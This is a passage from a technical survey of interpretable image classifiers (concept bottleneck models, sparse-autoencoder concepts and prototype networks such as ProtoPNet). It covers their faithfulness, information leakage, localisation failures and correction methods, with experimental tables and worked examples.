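On CUB, the detector found 97% of the concepts that the reference labels list as present, but about 28% of its detections were wrong. The detector searches only for phrases listed for the image's own class, so a visible yellow beak gets the label 0 if the language model did not mention yellow beaks for that species. The concept labels therefore contain information about the class, much as CUB's majority-vote labels do.

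With a head limited to an average of five concepts per class, VLG-CBM reached 75.8% on CUB and 73.2% on ImageNet. The label-free model reached 53.5% and 60.3% under the same limit.

None of these accuracies shows that the concept scores are right. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) checked the scores on 36 classes of synthetic pictures, each showing a single object, such as a red striped square, for which they knew every concept. For each model, they measured concept and class accuracy, then replaced the trained head with a fixed one that applies the correct rule for getting from concepts to classes.

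| How the concept layer learned | Concepts right | Class right, trained head | Class right, correct rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True labels, 25% of them flipped at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP similarities (label-free CBM) | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Similarities from DINOv3, a newer model | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO boxes (VLG-CBM) | 85% | 100% | 4% |
| True labels on very different-looking images (post-hoc CBM) | 77% | 100% | 21% |

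With CLIP's labels, the concept scores were right only slightly more often than a coin toss, yet the trained head was almost perfect because it had learned to decode whatever the scores contained. VLG-CBM's 85% is less impressive than it looks, because each object has only one shape, one colour and one texture, so a model that usually answers "absent" is often right. Grounding DINO did miss many of the concepts that were present. With the correct rule, VLG-CBM barely beat the 3% expected from guessing. The test is harsh, since these tools learned from natural photographs and the test pictures are geometric shapes on a white background. The tools would probably do better on birds, but nobody can check their concept scores on most real datasets.

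The first row shows that wrong labels are not always harmful. Schmalwasser and colleagues trace the damage to the average, over the training images, of

(assigned label − true label) × feature.

If the errors are random, this average is close to zero for every feature, and the concept layer still learns the intended concept. But if a labeller assigns "boat" whenever it sees water, the errors correlate with the water features, and the concept layer learns to detect water instead of boats.

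The last row shows the risk of borrowing example pictures from another dataset. The concept layer was right 98% of the time on the kind of picture it had learned from, but only 77% on the pictures it had to classify. Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest checking for this by training a small classifier to tell the two sets of pictures apart, which requires no concept labels. In their tests, the concept scores deteriorated more when this classifier could separate the two sets more accurately.

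### A layer of random concepts

A head can do well on meaningless scores for a simple algebraic reason. Suppose the backbone produces two features, z₁ and z₂, and the best class score is 3z₁ − z₂. Someone now inserts two arbitrary "concepts",

a = z₁ + z₂ and b = z₁ − z₂,

and names them "striped wing" and "red crown". The head can simply compute a + 2b, which equals 3z₁ − z₂, so accuracy does not change at all.

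Srivastava and colleagues prove a general version. For d features and k random concepts, a linear head can match any linear classifier on the features with an expected squared error of at most

λ_max · (1 − k/d) · ‖w‖²,

where w holds that classifier's weights and λ_max depends on the spread of the features. The bound falls steadily as concepts are added and reaches zero at k = d. In practice, a layer of 512 random directions got 68.9% on CUB with five concepts per class, well ahead of the label-free model's 53.5%.

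Many current concept layers have far more concepts than input features. In the versions that Zhang and colleagues tested in *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, CLIP's image encoder outputs 512 features, while the post-hoc and label-free models each use 4,589 concepts for ImageNet. A linear layer that is wider than its input need not discard any information. At least for models of this type, this undercuts Rasheed and colleagues' argument that concepts make a classifier robust by filtering out irrelevant variation. Any filtering has to come from the sparse head, which uses only some of the concepts for each class.

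### Decomposing a network in order to explain it

Asking a language model for concepts assumes that the network distinguishes the things people have words for. Concept extraction instead looks for patterns in the network's own features, and a person then interprets those patterns.

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, an early method that explains one class of a trained classifier at a time. ACE takes about 50 images of the class and segments each one at three resolutions, into 15, 50 and 80 pieces, to capture textures, parts and whole objects. It enlarges each segment to full image size, runs it through the network and records the features in a late layer. It then uses k-means clustering to group segments with similar features, drops the outliers from each cluster and treats each remaining cluster as a concept.

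To test a cluster's importance, ACE uses TCAV. It finds the direction v in feature space that points towards the cluster's segments, and then computes

importance = share of the class's images for which moving the features slightly along v raises the class score.

For ImageNet's basketball class, the most important concept was the players' jerseys rather than the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues found jerseys in 48 of the 50 training images they checked. A language model asked to describe a basketball might not mention jerseys.

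The clusters made sense to people. Thirty participants picked the odd one out among six segments 99% of the time, compared with 97% for human-labelled concepts. They agreed less on what to call the clusters, with an average of 56% using the most common word for a cluster or a synonym of it.

K-means puts each segment in exactly one cluster, but one patch of a photograph may show both feathers and a stripe. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, therefore replaced the clustering with matrix factorisation. Their method, ICE, collects the features into a matrix A with one row for every location in every image and one column for every feature. It then looks for two smaller matrices that

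minimise ‖A − WH‖², with no negative entries in W or H.

Each row of H is a concept, expressed as a direction in feature space. Each row of W lists how much of each concept is present at one location, so a column of W gives a heat map for one concept. Because the entries cannot be negative, concepts add together like the parts of an object and cannot cancel each other out. Of the factorisation methods compared, this version reproduced the network best and made the most sense to people.

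In a small invented case, the two concepts are (2, 1) and (0, 1), and one location has the features (4, 5). Since

(4, 5) = 2 × (2, 1) + 3 × (0, 1),

the location contains 2 units of the first concept and 3 of the second. If the classifier's weights on the features are 1 and 0.5, the class score is 4 + 2.5 = 6.5. One unit of the first concept is worth 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5, so it contributes 5, and the second contributes 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. Together they account for the full 6.5.

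On real images WH only approximates A, so the contributions add up to the score the network would give to the reconstructed features. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) points out that this score may differ from the one the network actually gave.

CRAFT (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2023) applies the same factorisation to the features of image crops. When a concept looks like a mixture, CRAFT factorises it again in an earlier layer to split it into simpler ones. It estimates each concept's importance by randomly varying the amounts of the concepts and measuring how much of the change in the class score is due to that concept.

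MCD, or multi-dimensional concept discovery, gives each concept a subspace, which is a set of several directions, because a single direction may be too narrow. Wheels in sunlight and wheels in shade might have somewhat different features, and a subspace has room for both. Vielhaben and colleagues (2023) find the groups by subspace clustering, which tries to write each feature vector as a combination of a few others and puts vectors that help to build one another in the same group. They then split every feature vector z exactly,

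z = z₁ + z₂ + … + zₖ + remainder,

with one piece per concept. If the network's last layer is linear, the contributions of the pieces and the remainder add up to the original score without any approximation error. The remainder has no meaning that a person could name, so the explanation is useful only when it is small.

ACE, ICE, CRAFT and MCD are post-hoc explanations, even when their arithmetic is exact, because the original network still makes the predictions and deleting the methods' output would not change any of them. This also limits how people can use them. Koh and colleagues observe that finding a direction for a concept inside an ordinary network does not show how to change the network's features so that only that concept changes. Running the last layer on ICE's reconstruction WH instead of on A produces a different classifier, whose predicted class depends only on the concepts.

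### Classifying from extracted concepts

Several recent models build such a classifier, usually with a new head. Many of them use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a feature vector z as a long list of numbers, almost all of them zero, and then rebuilds z from the list. A common form of the training loss is

‖z − D(E(z))‖² + λ‖E(z)‖₁,

where the encoder E produces the list and the decoder D rebuilds the features. The second term keeps most entries at zero. Each entry, or unit, has its own vector in the decoder, which is what the unit adds to the features when it is active.

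The units have no names at first. Discover-then-Name, which Rao and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains the autoencoder on CLIP features of a large general collection of images. It then compares each unit's decoder vector with CLIP's text vectors for a long list of words and names the unit after the word whose vector is closest. A linear head on the units predicts the class. The prediction doesn't use the names, so a bad name makes the explanation misleading without changing the predicted class.

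In newer models, researchers have tried to improve the names. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) describes a system in which a multimodal language model summarises what the highest-scoring images for a unit have in common. Language models then rate the concepts, with instructions to give high scores only to those that are visible, help to distinguish the classes and do not describe the background.

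*CFM* (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) applies the autoencoder to each patch of the image separately, so every concept comes with a map of where it is active. It has 8,192 concepts, of which about 12 are active in any one patch. During training, the first few units also have to rebuild the features without the rest, which encourages them to learn general concepts such as "turtle" and leaves details such as "turtle shell" to later units. A unit for a detail stores only what the detail adds to the general concept, so matching its vector alone to words works badly. *CFM* therefore adds the vectors of its parent concepts before choosing a name.

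Like ACE, *DCBM* (Prasse, Knab and colleagues, 2024) gets its concepts from pieces of images, but it uses them to classify. It runs a segmentation or detection model on about 50 training images per class and crops out everything that model finds. CLIP turns each crop into a vector, k-means groups the vectors into 2,048 clusters, and the average of each cluster becomes a concept. Each concept is named after the nearest common English word. The rest of the model works like a post-hoc CBM, with the same formula for the concept score and a sparse linear head. A user can also type in an unwanted concept, such as "stone", and remove every cluster close to it before training the head.

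The concepts come from crops, but the score measures their similarity to the features of the whole photograph, so a high score still doesn't show that a concept is present. Prasse and colleagues show a photograph of an ambulance that DCBM classified correctly, but its second most important concept was a stethoscope, which is not visible in the photograph. They also placed each test image in a grid with three others and measured how much of the evidence for its top five concepts came from the correct quarter. The share was 65% for photographs of scenes and 34% for birds, not far above the 25% expected by chance. Similar beaks and wings in the other three pictures partly explain the low figure for birds.

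DCBM's concepts transferred better than Discover-then-Name's to ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, embroidery and other renditions of ImageNet classes. The best version of DCBM misclassified 44.6% of these images, compared with 55.2% for Discover-then-Name, even though Discover-then-Name made fewer mistakes on ordinary photographs. Both are concept models, so this result does not show whether using concepts improves robustness.

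### Comparing patches with stored examples

A prototype model explains a prediction by pointing at examples: this patch looks like that patch from a training image. Chen, Li and colleagues introduced the best-known one, ProtoPNet, in *This Looks Like That* (2019). It needs only class labels. The backbone turns an image into a grid of feature vectors, one per patch, and the model stores a fixed number of prototype vectors for every class, ten per species for birds. The score of prototype p is

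s = max over patches z of log[(‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + ε)],

where ε is a tiny constant that keeps the score finite when the match is perfect. A squared distance of 0.1 gives a score of about 2.4, a distance of 1 gives 0.7, and a distance of 4 gives 0.2. A linear head adds up the scores, with positive weights mainly from a prototype to its own class.

Training has three stages. The first trains the backbone and the prototypes together. Besides the usual classification loss, one term pulls at least one patch of each image towards a prototype of the correct class, and another pushes all the image's patches away from the prototypes of other classes. The second stage replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from a training image of its class, so that users can be shown a real picture of it. The third stage retrains the head.

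Suppose a woodpecker class has one prototype for a red crown and one for a barred back, each with a weight of 1. A clear photograph with squared distances of 0.1 and 1 gets a score of 2.4 + 0.7 = 3.1. If a branch hides the crown, the model uses whichever patch looks most like one. At a squared distance of 4, this patch contributes 0.2, and the class score falls to 0.9. ProtoPNet would still display the patch as its best match for the crown, and a reader could tell that the match is poor only from the low score.

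In ProtoPNet, several of the ten prototypes can represent nearly the same patch. TesNet, by Wang and colleagues (2021), discourages such repeats by requiring the concept vectors of a class to be at right angles to one another. It also pushes the subspaces of different classes apart. TesNet scores a patch by its projection onto a concept vector, ⟨z, p⟩, and takes the maximum over the image.

In both models every prototype belongs to one class, so two species with the same red crown need two separate prototypes. PIP-Net, by Nauta and colleagues (2023), lets classes share prototypes. For every patch, it outputs one score per prototype. These scores add up to 1, and training pushes each patch to belong almost entirely to a single prototype. A prototype's highest score over all patches indicates whether it is present in the image, on a scale from 0 to 1. Before learning any classes, PIP-Net trains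 on pairs of differently altered copies of the same image and learns to assign matching patches to the same prototype. Its head is sparse and has no negative weights. If an image contains none of the known prototypes, every class score stays near zero, and the model can abstain.

All three compute the class from the prototype scores, so they are inherently interpretable in the same sense as a CBM. However, a prototype has no name, and Wittenmayer and colleagues note that users have to work out its meaning themselves. A pair of matching patches does not show whether the model matched the colour, the shape or the texture, and two patches that are close in feature space may not look alike to a person.

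### What each approach needs and where it fails

| | Named by text | Extracted from features | Prototypes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labels needed | Classes, plus a model trained on captions or boxes | Classes for the head; none to find the concepts | Classes |
| Who decides what a concept is | A language model or database | The clustering or factorisation; a person or CLIP names the result | Training on the class labels |
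| Typical failure | The score does not track the named thing | The concept is real but its name is wrong, or it mixes several things | The patches match for a reason the user cannot see |

All the models in the table below use CLIP's ViT-B/16 image encoder as their backbone, which makes their current accuracies easier to compare. The ImageNet and Places365 figures come from Wittenmayer and colleagues, except the one for the post-hoc CBM. That figure and the CUB column come from Zhang and colleagues. Places365 contains photographs of 365 kinds of scene.

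| Model | Source of concepts | ImageNet | Places365 | CUB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear classifier | none | 80.2% | 55.1% | – |
| CLIP with class names only | none | 68.6% | 41.2% | – |
| Post-hoc CBM | text | 72% | – | 78% |
| Label-free CBM | text | 75.4% | 50.6% | 75% |
| LaBo | text | 78.9% | – | – |
| DCBM | image crops | 70.5% | 50.9% | 76% |
| Discover-then-Name | sparse autoencoder | 79.5% | 55.1% | – |
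| CFM | sparse autoencoder on patches | 78.9% | 55.4% | – |

The autoencoder models are almost as accurate as the linear classifier. A layer with thousands of units trained to preserve the features would be expected to achieve this, so it is weak evidence that their concepts are meaningful. On ImageNet, DCBM is only 2 points better than CLIP with no training on the task. It does better on birds, where concepts cut from the dataset itself suit the fine distinctions between species. With a larger CLIP encoder, Prasse and colleagues measured 82.4% for DCBM on CUB, against 85.7% for a linear classifier.

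These comparisons do not include prototype models, whose published results use other backbones. ProtoPNet (2019) identified the species correctly in roughly 76% to 80% of CUB photographs cropped to the bird, and PIP-Net (2023) did so in about 82% to 84% of CUB photographs.

The text-based methods are the riskiest choice for medical images and other specialised subjects. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found CLIP unreliable for terms such as "blue whitish veil", a sign of melanoma. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend using expert labels for such subjects when they are available.

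## How a concept can mean different things in different images

A concept is consistent if the same score for it means the same thing in different images. A score of 0.8 for "striped wing" may not be consistent, because it may also encode the bird's species or come from the head rather than the wing. A user who sees that score on two photographs will still assume that it means the same thing in both. Prototypes have a related problem, since the same prototype can match different parts in different photographs.

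### Class information hidden in the scores

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), illustrate leakage with cats and dogs. Both animals have fur and a tail, so a head that receives only the true values of "fur" and "tail" cannot distinguish them. A concept predictor can make them distinguishable by scoring "fur" a little higher on cats and "tail" a little higher on dogs. In the invented numbers below, the head computes the cat score as 5 × fur and the dog score as 5 × tail.

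| Photograph | Fur | Tail | Cat score | Dog score | Predicted class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | 0.9 | 0.6 | 4.5 | 3.0 | cat |
| Dog | 0.6 | 0.9 | 3.0 | 4.5 | dog |
| Either, after a user sets both concepts to 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | tie |

A user who counts every score above 0.5 as "present" sees the same explanation for both animals. The fur scores of 0.9 and 0.6 both mean that the animal has fur, but the model can use the difference between them to identify the class. When the user correctly confirms that both concepts are present, that difference disappears and the prediction becomes no better than a guess.

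As with the hawk's tail score, joint training with a small λ can reward this behaviour. Accurate scores of 1 for both concepts give a total loss of 0.69. The scores in the table lower it to 0.21 at λ = 0.01 but raise it to 0.82 at λ = 1.

The usual formal definition says that a concept leaks class information when

I(predicted score; class) > I(true concept; class),

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. If half of the photographs show cats, the true value of "fur" reveals nothing about the class, while the fur score in the table reveals all of it, which is one bit.

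Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) found this on the knee X-rays in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* They trained models with one concept each and compared them with a predictor given the radiologists' true value for that concept. The predictor's grade error was 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. The jointly trained models had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, so their single score must have carried information beyond the concept itself. Models trained sequentially or independently did about as well as the predictor given true values, which suggested that joint training was the cause.

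Sequential training also leaked. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits, then trained a concept predictor on the rest with two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both concepts were therefore absent from every image. They froze the predictor and trained a second network to tell from its two scores whether a digit was odd or even. The second network was right 69% of the time, although the true concept values would have allowed only 50%.

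This happens because the score for "is a 4" varies with how far the image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", and some digits look more like a 4 than others. The score followed the main direction of variation among the images fairly closely (a correlation of −0.72), and that direction alone was enough to predict whether a digit was odd or even 86% of the time.

Predicted concept scores can carry information about the class even when the concepts have no meaning. Mahinpei and colleagues divided the space of images with random planes and used the side of each plane an image fell on as a concept. With 100 of these concepts, a classifier using the predicted scores distinguished odd from even digits 92% of the time, compared with 99% for a network that used the pixels directly.

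### Hard concepts and side channels

The obvious fix is to pass the head only zeros and ones, called hard concepts, instead of soft scores. In the cat and dog example, rounding turns both rows into (1, 1) and removes the leaked information.

Havasi and colleagues compared the two on CUB. They counted the concepts of a photograph as right only if all 112 were right.

| Model | All concepts right | Species right |
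| --- | --- | --- |
| Soft, joint, λ = 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, concepts predicted in sequence | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The model in the second row almost never got the whole list of concepts right, yet it named the species most accurately of the four. Koh and colleagues reported an error of about 3% at the same λ, but they counted each concept separately and their head took raw scores, which may explain some of the gap. Corrections also improved the hard models but quickly made the soft joint models less accurate.

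The last row comes from a model that predicts the concepts one at a time, using earlier predictions as inputs for later ones. It can learn, for example, that an animal with scales does not have fur. Training it on CUB took roughly 4.6 hours, compared with 53 minutes for a soft model. The hard models also had a two-layer network as their head, whereas the soft ones had a linear head. The two-layer head may account for some of the hard models' accuracy, but it no longer gives users a single weight to inspect for each concept.

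Hard concepts do not stop leakage completely. In Mahinpei and colleagues' test with 100 random planes, the zeros and ones alone still predicted odd or even 78% of the time. A long enough list of yes-or-no answers describes an image quite well, whatever the questions were. (The survey by Sinha and Zhang has this result the wrong way round and reports that hard concepts leak more than soft ones.)

Hard concepts also reduce accuracy when the concept list is too short. Mahinpei and colleagues built a toy task with three independent concepts, in which the class is 1 if at least two are present, and gave the model labels for only two of them. The true values of those two determine the class when they agree, but when they differ the class is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the best possible accuracy from those values is 75%. A jointly trained soft model got above 90% by encoding the third concept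 in the scores for the other two. Adding an unlabelled unit did not solve the problem, because the unit did not reliably learn the missing concept and the labelled scores still leaked information.

Havasi and colleagues had more success with a side channel of 100 unnamed yes-or-no concepts, which they trained together with hard named ones. On CUB with part of the concept list removed, the side channel recovered the accuracy that a soft model gets by leaking, and corrections still worked. A user who needs a full explanation can average the unnamed concepts out of the prediction and accept lower accuracy. The model also comes with an estimate of how much is missing,

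completeness = I(named concepts; class) / I(named concepts and image; class),

which is 1 when the image adds nothing to what the named concepts reveal about the class.

Recent measurements suggest that leakage is still common. Park shuffled the concept labels among the training images, so that the labels carried no information about the image or its class, and retrained each model. Park also replaced each model's concept scores with the correct values and checked whether accuracy fell, as it should if the model relies on something besides the concepts. Park's latent class model passed both tests, but the label-free CBM leaked strongly through its continuous scores.

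*Measuring What Matters* reports average excess class information per concept of 0.05 for an ordinary CBM, 0.10 for concept embeddings and 0.11 for ProbCBM, from one training run each. An energy-based variant scored almost zero, but only because it predicts the class from the image instead of from its concepts, so its low leakage is not a reason to prefer it.

### Concepts predicted from the wrong part of the image

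A concept score can also be inconsistent across images without revealing the class, if the network predicts the concept from something that usually accompanies it. Margeloiu and colleagues looked for this with saliency maps. For "wing pattern", the influential pixels covered the whole bird, and for "leg colour" they missed the leg. Independent training did not help. They add that saliency methods may be poorly suited to concept models, so the maps are weak evidence by themselves.

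Covering up parts of the image is a more direct test. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, blacked out one part at a time and measured

|score of the concept after masking − score before|.

If the "tail colour" score comes from the tail, hiding the tail should change the score a lot, and hiding a separate part such as the head should change it very little. The table gives the average changes. COCO contains images of everyday scenes, and its concepts are objects such as bowls and spoons. The shapes images are synthetic, and each position in them holds either a triangle or a square.

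| Images | Model | Concept's own part hidden | Another part hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CUB | Ordinary CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB | Label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| CUB | Concept embeddings | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| COCO | Ordinary CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Shapes | Ordinary CBM | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Shapes | Concept embeddings | 0.380 | 0.355 |

For birds, the choice of which part to hide made almost no difference. In one example, the network still predicted the tail colour when the tail was blacked out, presumably from the colour of the body and head.

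Raman and colleagues suggest that concept embeddings and ProbCBM may help, because an attacker had somewhat less influence on their scores in the synthetic images. The masking results are evidence against this, because on the shapes the ordinary model distinguished the right position from the others very well, while the embedding model barely did.

CUB's majority-vote labels reward this kind of guessing, since they cover even parts that are out of the frame. Raman and colleagues also give a bound for how well such guessing can work. Suppose that s clues from other concepts each occur in at least a share β of the images, and that each predicts the concept with an error of at most α. Some predictor that never uses the concept's own part then has an error of at most

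α + (1 − β)ˢ.

With eight clues, each present in 30% of the images and right 95% of the time, this comes to 0.05 + 0.7⁸, or about 11%. (The second term is the chance that no clue is present, which assumes that the clues occur independently.)

Correlated concepts explain only part of the problem. In the synthetic images, the shape at one position reveals nothing about the others, and the networks predicted every concept correctly. Raman and colleagues then searched for changes to the rest of the image that would alter a concept's score while leaving its own shape untouched. These changes moved the scores by at least 0.4 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and by more than 0.9 in networks with seven layers. Deeper networks did worse even with the number of parameters held constant. The search could change the other pixels by any amount, so this is a severe test, but it shows that perfect concept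 accuracy does not guarantee that a concept predictor relies on the right part of the image.

Adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training set, left these changes at 0.6 or more. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, reduced them to 0.5 but lowered accuracy. As Raman and colleagues included more combinations of concepts in the training data, the scores differed less between ordinary images that share the same true value. This is hard to do with CUB because some combinations, such as a robin with a duck's bill, don't exist in nature and so can't be photographed.

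### Training a concept to use the right region

Another approach is to add a loss for looking in the wrong place. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, divide the image into patches and compute two maps for each concept. The map V shows how much each patch influences the concept score. The map M shows how closely each patch matches a learned prototype of the concept, with CLIP's similarity scores guiding which prototypes belong to which patches. The extra loss is

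L_local = Σₖ KL(Vₖ ‖ Mₖ),

where KL is again the distance between two lists of probabilities.

Suppose an image has four patches, and M gives the tail patch a share of 0.7 and the other three 0.1 each. A "tail colour" score that depends equally on all four patches has a loss of 0.43. If the shares of influence change to 0.6 for the tail patch and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 for the others, the loss falls to 0.05.

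Jeon and colleagues report better localisation than the label-free CBM and VLG-CBM, at comparable accuracy. Three of their four localisation measures use Grad-CAM, a saliency method that multiplies features by their average gradients. The map V uses the same calculation, so those three measures partly check whether training met its objective. The fourth measure, which blacks out the box around a concept and records how far the score falls, is more convincing.

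The method needs no human labels for the locations, but it depends on CLIP to find them. If CLIP matches "barred black feather" to a branch, the loss will train the concept predictor to use the branch. Better localisation also does not guarantee correct detection. On photographs of cars, Jeon and colleagues' model localised concepts much better than VLG-CBM, but GPT-4o judged that a smaller share of the concepts behind its predictions were in the picture.

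### Prototypes that move to another part

A prototype can match different parts in different images, although prototype models seem less prone to this problem because they show the user which patch they matched. ProtoPNet takes the best match anywhere in the image, and nothing in its formula requires that match to be on the same part each time. *This Looks Like That* reports that the patches nearest to a ProtoPNet prototype generally share one meaning, such as the head of a black-footed albatross.

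In an invented example, a car prototype shows a wheel. In one photograph, the front wheel has a squared distance of 0.10 from the prototype and the back wheel 0.12, so the front wheel is the best match, with a score of 2.40. A shadow then raises the front wheel's distance to 0.14, which makes the back wheel the best match, with a score of 2.23. The class score hardly changes, but the explanation has moved to the other end of the car. If both wheels are hidden, the best match might be a round sign in the background. Concepts extracted by clustering or factorisation have the same weakness, because a direction in feature space for "wheel" does not specify which wheel.

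Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, moved a prototype on purpose. They took bird photographs in which ProtoPNet had correctly matched a head prototype to the bird's head, and searched for noise that lowers the similarity there and raises it on the stomach:

maximise (average similarity on the stomach − average similarity on the head).

The noise covered only the patches involved and could change each pixel value by at most 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. People could not see the difference and the species prediction stayed correct, but the model now matched the head prototype to the stomach, with an even higher similarity than before. Hoffmann and colleagues give examples for three backbones but no success rate over the whole test set, so the experiment shows that this failure is possible but not how easy it is to cause.

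In their other experiment, which involved no attacker, Hoffmann and colleagues saved the training images of 100 of the 200 species as heavily compressed JPEG files, as might happen if a dataset came from two sources. The trained ProtoPNet matched compressed test images to its prototypes very well, but similarity and accuracy both dropped sharply on uncompressed versions of the same photographs. The prototypes represented compression artefacts as well as bird parts. A user could not tell this from the explanation, which only shows two patches that look alike.

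Hoffmann and colleagues found that adversarial training and more varied training images make ProtoPNet more robust, but less accurate. Later work has tried to repair the prototypes themselves:

- *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) splits a prototype that covers several things. One of its examples had confused a bird's head with its wing, and became two prototypes. Splitting ten prototypes raised their average purity, a measure of how far each one sticks to a single part, from 0.84 to 0.90 without lowering accuracy. The same source lists ProtoPNet's purity as 0.44.
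- *ProtoQuant* (2026) starts from the observation that a slight change to an image can activate a completely different set of prototypes. In its tests, its own model kept its accuracy and its ranking of prototypes better than the alternatives. It did not clearly beat them on whether a prototype stays in the same location.
- LucidPPN trains with part outlines from a separate segmentation network. According to *OPAL* (2026), it keeps its prototypes on the same part more consistently than any other model in the comparison, but it depends on that extra network to find the parts.

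*OPAL* also removed the two mechanisms that keep its prototypes consistent. Accuracy stayed the same, but consistency and stability got much worse, so a builder who checks only accuracy would not notice the difference.

### Corrections that fail on unfamiliar images

Leaked information is most useful when the concept list is incomplete, and concept embeddings and residual channels are designed partly to carry it. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens to that information when the image is unlike the training images. A doctor might recognise every finding on a noisy X-ray and correct all the concept scores, after which one would expect the model to do well.

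In an ordinary concept bottleneck model (CBM), setting "curved beak" to 1 gives the classification head the same input for that concept whether the photograph was clean or noisy. Once a user has corrected all the concepts, noise can no longer affect the class prediction, so the model is as accurate on noisy images as on clean ones.

In a concept embedding model, the same correction selects v⁺, the vector for "present", which the network computes from the image. Suppose that v⁺ is (1.0, 0.5) for a clean photograph and (−0.4, 2.0) for a noisy one, and that the head's weights for "hawk" are (2, −1). The beak then adds 1.5 to the hawk score for the clean photograph and subtracts 2.8 for the noisy one, even though the user has confirmed the beak in both. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning. In their experiments with random black and white pixels, embedding models were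 much less accurate on noisy images than on clean ones, even after every concept had the right value.

Their remedy, MixCEM, gives each concept a pair of fixed vectors that are the same for every image, and adds an image-specific part r(x) whose size depends on how certain the concept prediction is:

v⁺ = fixed vector + (1 − H(p)) · r(x).

H(p) is the entropy of the predicted probability p, which is 0 when the prediction is certain and 1 when p = 0.5. At p = 0.9 the model keeps 53% of the image-specific part, and at p = 0.6 only 3%. This works to the extent that concept predictions become less certain on unfamiliar images, as they did on the noisy bird photographs. MixCEM also trains on a version of the task in which the head receives only the fixed vectors for the true concepts. During training, it randomly drops image-specific parts so that the head can classify images without them.

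On noisy images, corrections helped MixCEM far more than they helped the earlier embedding models. The largest gain was about 48%, on animal photographs with a tenth of the usual concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also wanted accuracy after a correction to be at least as high as the corrected concepts alone would allow. MixCEM usually met this standard, with exceptions on CIFAR-10 and briefly on the celebrity photographs, where the concept labels are unreliable.

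MixCEM loses little accuracy on clean images. It identified the species correctly in 76.5% of CUB images, against 76.7% for concept embeddings, and was at most about 2 points behind the best concept model on the other datasets. It has more parameters and settings to tune, and it averages 50 randomly varied predictions for each image.

Without corrections, though, MixCEM was not very robust. On CUB with a quarter of the concepts, noise in 5% of the pixels cut its accuracy from 74.5% to 29.7%, and that of concept embeddings from 74.4% to 24.1%. MixCEM mainly lets a person repair the prediction afterwards, and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues point out that this fails if the image is too damaged for the person to recognise the concepts either. The entropy gate also doesn't help when the concept predictor is confident and wrong, which an attacker would try to cause.

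### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga, who led that work, has since argued in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) that researchers are too hostile to leakage. The paper points out that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a model that uses only the listed concepts will be inaccurate. On this view, leakage is benign if it supplies the class information that the listed concepts lack and stays separate from the part of each score that a correction changes.

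To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds the same kind of loss as Marcou and colleagues' residual model,

L_int = class loss after setting every listed concept to its true value.

A model can reduce this loss only by combining the true concepts with other information from the image, so training discourages it from ignoring corrections. For concept embeddings, the extra step lengthened training by about 10%.

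The main test used 22 of CUB's concepts to compare a leaky model, which had 500 additional unnamed units and was trained with L_int, with an independently trained CBM that had almost no leakage. The leaky model identified 73.3% of species correctly and the non-leaky model 47.6%, although they predicted the concepts about equally well. The leaky model also improved more when Espinosa Zarlenga corrected its concepts. For each species, an average of 4.3 of the five largest weights were on the same concepts in both models. The overlap between two training runs of the non-leaky model was 4.5. When the leaky model was trained without L_int, its overlap with the non-leaky model was only 2.0.

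This is good evidence that corrections can still be useful despite leakage, and the leaky model is the better choice for someone who mainly wants accuracy on familiar images. The comparison of weights is less reassuring about explanations. Five large weights on named concepts can matter less than 500 small ones on unnamed units, and the 26-point difference in accuracy suggests that the unnamed units contribute a lot to the predictions. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful and that a non-leaky model with an incomplete list of concepts can't offer a better one.

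Espinosa Zarlenga concedes more about robustness, accepting that leakage can make corrections fail when the images change and can help a model learn shortcuts, but regards shortcuts as a problem of neural networks in general.

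## Measures of concept quality

A model can classify an image correctly even when its concepts leak information, respond to the wrong region or shift between parts. Researchers have devised measures for each fault, but a measure that detects one often misses the others. Purity, pureness and impurity have easily confused names but are different measures, and lower scores are better for two of them.

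### Concept accuracy and rare concepts

The simplest measure compares predicted concepts with concept labels. It usually counts a score above 0.5 as "present" and reports

concept accuracy = correct image–concept pairs / all image–concept pairs.

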